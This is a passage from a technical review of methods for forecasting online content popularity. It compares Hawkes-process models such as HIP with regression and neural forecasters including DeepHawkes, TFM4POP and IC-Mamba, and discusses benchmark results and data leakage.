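B(x, y) = F(x) − F(y) − F′(y)(x − y),

where x is the observed count, y is the expected count and F is a convex function. Choosing F(x) = x² gives HIP's squared error, while F(x) = x log x gives the Poisson loss. The choice changes how much each day matters. Under the Poisson loss, a 10% miss on a day with 10,000 views counts only about 100 times as much as one on a day with 100 views, so the quiet months have more influence on the fit than in HIP.

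HIP also compares each day's count with the expected intensity at the end of the day instead of the expected total for the day. If the expected rate falls steadily from 1,500 to 500 views per day over one day, the expected total is 1,000 views, but HIP compares the count with 500. Rizoiu and colleagues report that their process forecast the popularity of YouTube videos better than HIP.

The method is weak because it uses only the mean. Suppose someone counts the shared video's views from upload and outside interest stays constant. With ten-minute delays, the expected rate rises from 200 views per day to 1,000 within hours. The expected totals are 972 views on the first day and 1,000 on each later day (an original calculation). An unshared video with 1,000 outside views a day has nearly the same expected totals. They differ by 28 views on the first day, much less than the shared video's daily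 standard deviation of 155.

As with forecasts, treating the counts as Poisson makes the error bars on the parameters too small, by a factor of about five for the shared video.

Good data on outside events can make up for much of this. Rizoiu and colleagues show how to enter these events either as exact times or as daily counts spread evenly over each day. If a platform records that 200 of a video's 1,000 daily views came from outside, the mean alone gives n = 0.8. Shares and tweets are less informative because nobody knows how many views each one brings. A video with many direct views per tweet and little sharing can have the same totals as one with fewer direct views and more sharing.

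### Exact tweet times with daily views

A researcher may have exact times for tweets about a video but only daily totals for its views. Calderon, Soen and Rizoiu combine the two in *Linking Across Data Granularity*. They start from a Hawkes process in which views and tweets can each trigger both views and tweets, then average over the unknown view times while keeping the known tweet times. The expected rate of views becomes

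ξ(t) = b(t) + ∫ φᵥᵥ(t − u) ξ(u) du + Σ φᵥₓ(t − xⱼ),

with the integral over all earlier times u and the sum over all earlier tweet times xⱼ. Here φᵥᵥ is the kernel for views triggered by views, and φᵥₓ is the kernel for views triggered by tweets. The rate of tweets has the same form, with its own background rate and kernels.

The likelihood also combines the two kinds of data. Each day's views contribute a Poisson term, N log Ξ − Ξ, and the tweets contribute the usual likelihood for known event times. The model can therefore be fitted without inventing times for millions of views.

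Exact tweet times can help estimate the delay between a tweet and the views it triggers, even when daily tweet counts can't. If the views that a tweet directly triggers come six hours later on average, 14% of them come after midnight for a tweet posted at noon, and 85% for one posted at 11 p.m. (an original calculation). Many tweets posted at different times of day therefore give some information about the delay, even though the views are daily totals.

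In simulations, the method approximately recovered the parameters when one series kept its exact times, but recovery worsened as the intervals got longer. When all the series were counts, recovery was poor. This is expected because the method then uses only average behaviour, with no exact event times from which to trace effects.

The method was better at recovering the overall strength of triggering, which matters most for final size. With several types of event, the equivalent of the branching ratio is the spectral radius, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of branching ratios, which has to be below 1 for cascades to die out. In Lambe and colleagues' simulations, the spectral radius was 0.83, although no single branching ratio was above 0.6.

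Poor parameter recovery did not always mean poor forecasts. In the YouTube test described earlier, the version that treated everything as counts gave the best forecasts for the random sample, which was mostly steady. Exact tweet times improved forecasts only for the more variable videos.

### Counts of missing retweets

Data from a single Twitter cascade can also include both exact times and counts. Twitter's interface often supplied only a sample of retweets, but each came with the number of retweets so far. If one observed retweet is the 10th and the next is the 14th, three are missing between them. *Interval-censored Transformer Hawkes* uses both the observed times and the number missing from each gap.

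Their likelihood has a log-intensity term for each observed retweet and a Poisson term for the number of retweets missing from each gap, much as in the mixed model for tweets and views. A transformer, the type of neural network used in large language models, calculates the intensity from the whole sequence instead of from a background rate and a kernel, so the fitted model has no branching ratio.

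In tests on retweet cascades about YouTube videos, both the new model and an earlier transformer, which used only the observed times, predicted final popularity clearly better than HawkesN or the Mean Behavior Poisson process. The new model had lower mean and median percentage errors than the earlier transformer. Training it first on cascades from the previous year removed this advantage.

Every method in the test could use the times of the observed retweets, if only as boundaries between counts, so the test does not show how the model would do with daily view counts alone. The two transformers also encode the data differently, so the test does not isolate the benefit of the missing counts. A separate experiment isolated that benefit when predicting a video's category from its retweet patterns. Adding the missing counts raised the score only from 0.495 to 0.499, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

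## Accuracy compared with regression and neural forecasters

Forecasting a video's views doesn't require estimating its branching ratio. A regression can learn from old videos how early views relate to later ones, and a neural network can learn more complicated relations. Neither has to assume that views trigger more views. A Hawkes model is worth fitting only if it forecasts better than these methods or helps answer questions that they can't.

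### Multiplying the early count

The simplest rival needs one number per video. Szabo and Huberman (2008), in *Predicting the popularity of online content*, followed 7,146 YouTube videos from the site's list of recent uploads, which included unpopular ones. They compared each video's views after 7 days with its views after 30 days and found that

ln(views at day 30) = ln(views at day 7) + ln 2.13 + noise.

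A video with 1,000 views after a week should therefore have about 2,130 after a month. The factor is the same for all videos, so a video with twice as many views after a week should also have twice as many after a month.

The best forecast also depends on the error measure. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, 2,130 is the median outcome. Szabo and Huberman multiply the median by e^(σ²/2) to get the average. For squared percentage errors they use a lower forecast, which under the same assumption is the median times e^(−3σ²/2). With σ = 0.5, the three forecasts for this video are 2,130, 2,410 and 1,460 views (an original calculation). A method that forecasts the average can therefore lose a comparison just because the error measure favors a different forecast.

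The method's forecasts of the 30-day total came within about 10% after two hours on Digg, a site where users voted on news stories, but took ten days to do so on YouTube. Digg stories stopped collecting votes after a day or so, while people kept finding YouTube videos through search.

Lerman and Hogg (2010), in *Using a Model of Social Dynamics to Predict Popularity of News*, object that the regression exploits a correlation without specifying a mechanism. But specifying a mechanism does not always change the forecast. Suppose all videos have the same branching ratio and kernel, and each gets its outside views in one burst at upload. Under a Hawkes model, the expected views by day 7 and by day 30 are then both proportional to the size of the burst, so their ratio is the same for every video, as the regression assumes.

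A Hawkes model can do better when early view histories reveal differences between videos. Suppose two videos each got 1,000 views in their first week, but one got 20 on the last day and the other got 300. If both now fade at ρ = 0.1 per day, the closed form used for Facebook posts predicts about 180 more views by day 30 for the first and 2,700 for the second. The regression predicts 1,130 for both. However, a regression that takes each day's views as a separate input can also learn this difference. This kind of regression beat HIP when neither method knew the future promotion.

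### A neural network modelled on the Hawkes process

Cao, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *DeepHawkes*, tried to combine the accuracy of deep learning with the interpretable parts of a Hawkes process. Like a Hawkes model, DeepHawkes adds up the effects of all retweets so far, but it learns the parts:

1. For influence, it replaces the follower count with an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns for each user.
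2. For self-excitation, a recurrent network reads the chain of users through which each retweet came, starting with the original poster. Users who passed the post on early appear in many chains and so count many times.
3. For decay, it learns a separate weight for each range of elapsed time, without assuming an exponential or a power law.
4. It adds up the weighted chains, and a final network turns the sum into a forecast of how many more retweets will come.

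DeepHawkes learns from thousands of finished cascades instead of fitting one. It has no intensity, background rate or branching ratio, so it is not a Hawkes process. In recent comparisons, it is often the only method with any connection to Hawkes processes, but its poor score would be weak evidence of how accurately a Hawkes model fitted by maximum likelihood predicts popularity.

### Recent results with individual shares

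Most newer methods also learn from the network of who shared from whom. CasFlow and CasCN use graph models to compute a summary of that network. CasDO and CasFT (2024) use diffusion models. "Diffusion" here refers to generative networks trained to remove noise, not to the spread of a post.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Multi-View Information Cascade Popularity Prediction* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network that other researchers had trained on millions of artificial tables. The network takes a table of old posts with known outcomes, plus a row for a new post, and predicts the new post's outcome. Each row contains simple statistics about the early retweets and the users, and compressed descriptions of the text, images and sharing network. A second neural network tracks the exact timing of the retweets.

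This method, TFM4POP, was tested on 7,205 Twitter cascades and 33,455 Sina Weibo cascades about trending events. One hour after each original post, every method forecast how many more retweets it would receive within three days of posting for Twitter and one day for Weibo. The error measure is the mean squared logarithmic error (MSLE), the average squared difference between the base-2 logarithms of the predicted and actual numbers. An MSLE of 1 means that forecasts are typically off by a factor of two.

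| Method | MSLE, Twitter | MSLE, Weibo |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on simple features | 1.64 | 4.25 |
| Small neural network on simple features | 1.45 | 3.04 |
| DeepHawkes | 1.64 | 3.51 |
| CasFlow | 1.68 | 3.02 |
| CasDO | 1.36 | 2.58 |
| CasFT | 1.36 | 2.58 |
| TFM4POP | 1.24 | 2.23 |

On Twitter, the typical error falls only slightly, from a factor of 2.4 for linear regression to 2.2 for TFM4POP. On Weibo, it falls from 4.2 to 2.8, a useful improvement. DeepHawkes is only as accurate as linear regression on Twitter, and the small neural network is more accurate than DeepHawkes on both platforms.

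Exact timing, the information a Hawkes model relies on most, made little difference to accuracy on Twitter. When Zhu and colleagues removed the network that processes it, the MSLE rose only from 1.23 to 1.24, but on Weibo, with half an hour of observation, it rose from 2.66 to 3.40. The model still had simple statistics that included the speed of spreading, so the test measures what exact timing adds to a summary of timing. The Weibo result fits the earlier finding that exact tweet times helped most for videos whose activity was changing.

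*Physics-Informed Neural Network with Adaptive Clustering Learning Mechanism for Information Popularity Prediction* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports a different ranking. Its network, PIACN, is physics-informed, meaning that training penalises departures from a known law, in this case the Richards curve. This S-shaped curve levels off at a finite limit, so the final size stays finite, unlike in a Hawkes model with n above 1. The curve fits the average growth of posts with an R² of 0.99, but this is weak evidence that it fits single posts, because averaging smooths out their differences.

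Jin and colleagues used the Weibo dataset that Cao and colleagues had published with DeepHawkes. The dataset records every retweet of 119,313 posts for 24 hours. After one hour of observation, the MSLE was 3.70 for linear regression, 3.47 for a small neural network, 2.45 for DeepHawkes, 2.21 for CasFlow and 1.82 for PIACN. DeepHawkes easily beat the simple methods here, including the kind of small network that beat it in the other study. The choice of posts and simple features probably matters as much as the choice of model.

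In *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction*, Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2026) blame such conflicts on the lack of common tests. Studies differ in their platforms, observation windows, inputs and even what they predict.

### Testing on later posts

Many studies split their cascades into training and test sets at random, which can leak information from the future. Suppose a football final doubles retweeting on a Sunday evening. A random split puts some of that evening's posts in the training set with their final counts, so the model can learn how posts from that evening grew. A forecaster working that evening would not have those counts yet.

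In *From Leakage to Fidelity*, first circulated in October 2025, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2027) measured how much this matters. They split each dataset into four consecutive periods of equal length, trained models to predict activity in the second period from activity in the first, and tested them by predicting the fourth from the third. The table compares the resulting MSLE with the MSLE from a random split, for citations of physics papers and for hashtags on Twitter.

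| Method | Citations, random | Citations, in time order | Twitter, random | Twitter, in time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CasFlow | 1.06 | 2.66 | 1.30 | 1.24 |
| CasTemp | 1.07 | 1.92 | 1.24 | 1.17 |
| CasCN | 1.19 | 2.50 | 1.24 | 1.19 |
| CTCP | 1.36 | 2.80 | 1.57 | 1.45 |
| DeepHawkes | 1.43 | 2.52 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| VNOIP | 1.74 | 2.40 | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| CasDO | 2.08 | 4.84 | 1.91 | 2.10 |

For citations, respecting time order raised the errors by 38% to 151%, and CasFlow fell from first place to fifth. On Twitter, six of the seven methods did slightly better when time order was respected. Results on Weibo were mixed, and CasCN fell from third place to last. Peng and colleagues also tested promotions on the shopping site Taobao, where most methods also did better that way.

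Leakage is therefore a serious problem for some datasets, but it does not explain all the changes. The time-ordered division also changes the task. With a random division, a model is given each cascade from its beginning, while with a time-ordered division it is given all cascades active in a certain period, including those of papers that are already years old. That could make citations harder to predict even without leakage. The time-ordered division also did not reduce the overlap in users between training and test sets, which rose in three of the four datasets.

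In a stricter test, Peng and colleagues removed the shared users altogether. DeepHawkes's MSLE on Twitter rose from 1.27 to 2.09, while CasFlow's fell from 1.24 to 1.13. DeepHawkes seems to rely heavily on recognising particular users on Twitter, although it did not get worse on the other datasets.

Earlier rankings of neural methods are therefore unreliable, especially for citations. CasTemp came first in every time-ordered test, but it is the benchmark designers' own method. CasDO was among the best in the test by Zhu and colleagues but came last on Twitter under both divisions of the data, so leakage can't be the only reason that rankings disagree.

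The benchmark includes neither a classical Hawkes model nor Szabo and Huberman's regression. A Hawkes model fitted to one item uses no data from other items, so it can't benefit from this kind of leak, and a random division gives competing models trained on other items an unfair advantage. In the SEISMIC test and the news-tweet test by Mishra and colleagues, the training tweets were earlier than the test tweets, which avoided the problem.

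### Methods that can run on counts

Many of these methods are no use to someone who has only the daily views of a video.

| Method | What it needs for each item | Can it use daily totals? |
|---|---|---|
| Szabo and Huberman's regression | One early count | Yes |
| HIP and the Mean Behavior Poisson process | Counts per interval, and promotion if known | Yes |
| IC-Mamba | Counts at any intervals, text and account details | Yes |
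| SEISMIC | The time and follower count of every share | No |
| DeepHawkes | The time of every share and the chain of users behind it | No |
| CasFlow, CasFT and TFM4POP | The times of shares and the sharing network | No |

The regression and IC-Mamba also need a collection of old items to learn from. *CasHyper* (Wang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) predicts which user will share a post next, rather than a count, so it needs the identity of everyone who has shared the post so far.

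IC-Mamba is the most relevant newcomer for coarse data. Tian, Booth and colleagues (2025), in *Before It's Too Late*, designed it for Facebook posts with running totals of likes, shares, comments and emoji reactions, recorded at irregular intervals. It is a state-space model, which stores a summary of the past in a list of numbers h, called the state. After a gap of length Δ, it updates the state by

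new h = e^(AΔ) × old h + B × (new data),

where A and B are matrices that it learns. A longer gap changes the old state more, so the model can take account of uneven intervals. The one-number recursion for a Hawkes process with an exponential kernel works in much the same way.

Tian and colleagues observed each post for six hours and forecast its total engagement. They trained on the earliest 70% of posts and tested on the latest 15%. The table gives results for 78,030 posts connected with the Australian bushfires of 2019–2020 and for 746,653 posts from 41 accounts that experts had examined for coordinated disinformation.

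| Method | Error (RMSE), bushfires | R², bushfires | Error (RMSE), disinformation | R², disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Behavior Poisson process | 0.183 | 0.66 | 0.222 | 0.57 |
| Interval-censored Transformer Hawkes | 0.156 | 0.71 | 0.187 | 0.64 |
| Transformer Hawkes | 0.149 | 0.73 | 0.179 | 0.65 |
| Mamba, the standard state-space model | 0.124 | 0.78 | 0.150 | 0.71 |
| IC-Mamba | 0.118 | 0.79 | 0.143 | 0.72 |

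A lower root mean squared error (RMSE) is better. The Mean Behavior Poisson process has the largest errors, but it is the only method in the table with separate parameters for each post. The others are trained on tens of thousands of posts, so the gap reflects both more flexible models and more data. The two transformers rank in between. The version designed for interval-censored data did slightly worse than the plain one, although the text of the study states the opposite.

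IC-Mamba's small lead over standard Mamba is doubtful. Tian and colleagues pretrained IC-Mamba on the full engagement histories of 1.78 million posts from the same two collections, which is as many posts as the collections contain. The pretraining therefore apparently included the test posts, so the model may have already seen the outcomes it later had to forecast.

Without text, IC-Mamba's error on the bushfire posts rose only from 0.118 to 0.123, so a model with little more than counts and account details can do well. But the study did not compare it with a simple regression, and multiplying the six-hour count by a constant might have been nearly as accurate. The results also do not show how IC-Mamba would perform on daily totals, since six hours of observation is less than a day.

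A tabular foundation model could also take daily totals as its columns, which would make it an obvious alternative to HIP, but Zhu and colleagues tested theirs only with individual retweets.

### What accuracy leaves out

A Hawkes model has few parameters and needs only the item's own history, while the neural methods need thousands of finished cascades. This is an advantage on a new platform, or for someone who can't get data on other people's videos. It also helps after a platform changes how it counts views, since a regression trained on old videos may then have the wrong growth factor.

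However, a single history is often too short to estimate a branching ratio and a kernel from. In the Bluesky discussion threads collected by Sahu and colleagues, the median thread had two posts after ten minutes and ended with seven, even though they left out threads that were already finished. A method trained on other threads can at least forecast that a new thread will end up like similar ones.

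A Hawkes model can also need less computation than a neural network, though not less than a regression on early counts, which needs almost none. Haimovich and colleagues point out that the inputs of deep models grow with the number of past events, so these models need a lot of computation for posts with millions of views. On the Twitter data used by Peng and colleagues, the fastest method apart from their own took 1.7 hours to train.

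The main reason to prefer a Hawkes model is that it can estimate the effect of promotion. HIP, for example, estimates how many views an extra share would bring. DeepHawkes provides no such estimate, and Szabo and Huberman's regression counts 1,000 views bought through advertising the same as any others, so it would forecast 1,130 more views by day 30 even if none of those viewers shared the video.

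But HIP's answer depends on parameters that the data may not determine. *Universal scaling behavior and Hawkes process of videos' views on Bilibili.com* (2022) fits HIP's model to view counts recorded every three hours for a week on Bilibili, a Chinese video site, using on-screen comments as the outside influence. The forecasts of when views would peak looked good for the few videos shown, but the fitted parameters were unstable. The researchers suspect that the six parameters are correlated, so that a change in one can offset a change in another.

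The accurate peak times are also weak evidence that the model is right, because people post these comments while watching. HIP's use of shares had the same problem.

The same forecast of daily views fits both the shared and the unshared video described earlier, although promotion would affect them very differently. Even a more accurate forecast would therefore not show whether a Hawkes model's estimate of promotion's effect is correct. With only daily counts, that estimate depends on an assumption about sharing, and the model's forecast has to be judged against regression on accuracy.

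The case for a Hawkes model is stronger when the time of every share is known. Its fitted parameters can then improve a trained forecaster even if they are inexact, as they did in the hybrid model of Mishra and colleagues. Someone with an archive of old cascades can test whether the parameters still help by training a tabular model with and without them and comparing the accuracy of the two versions on later posts.
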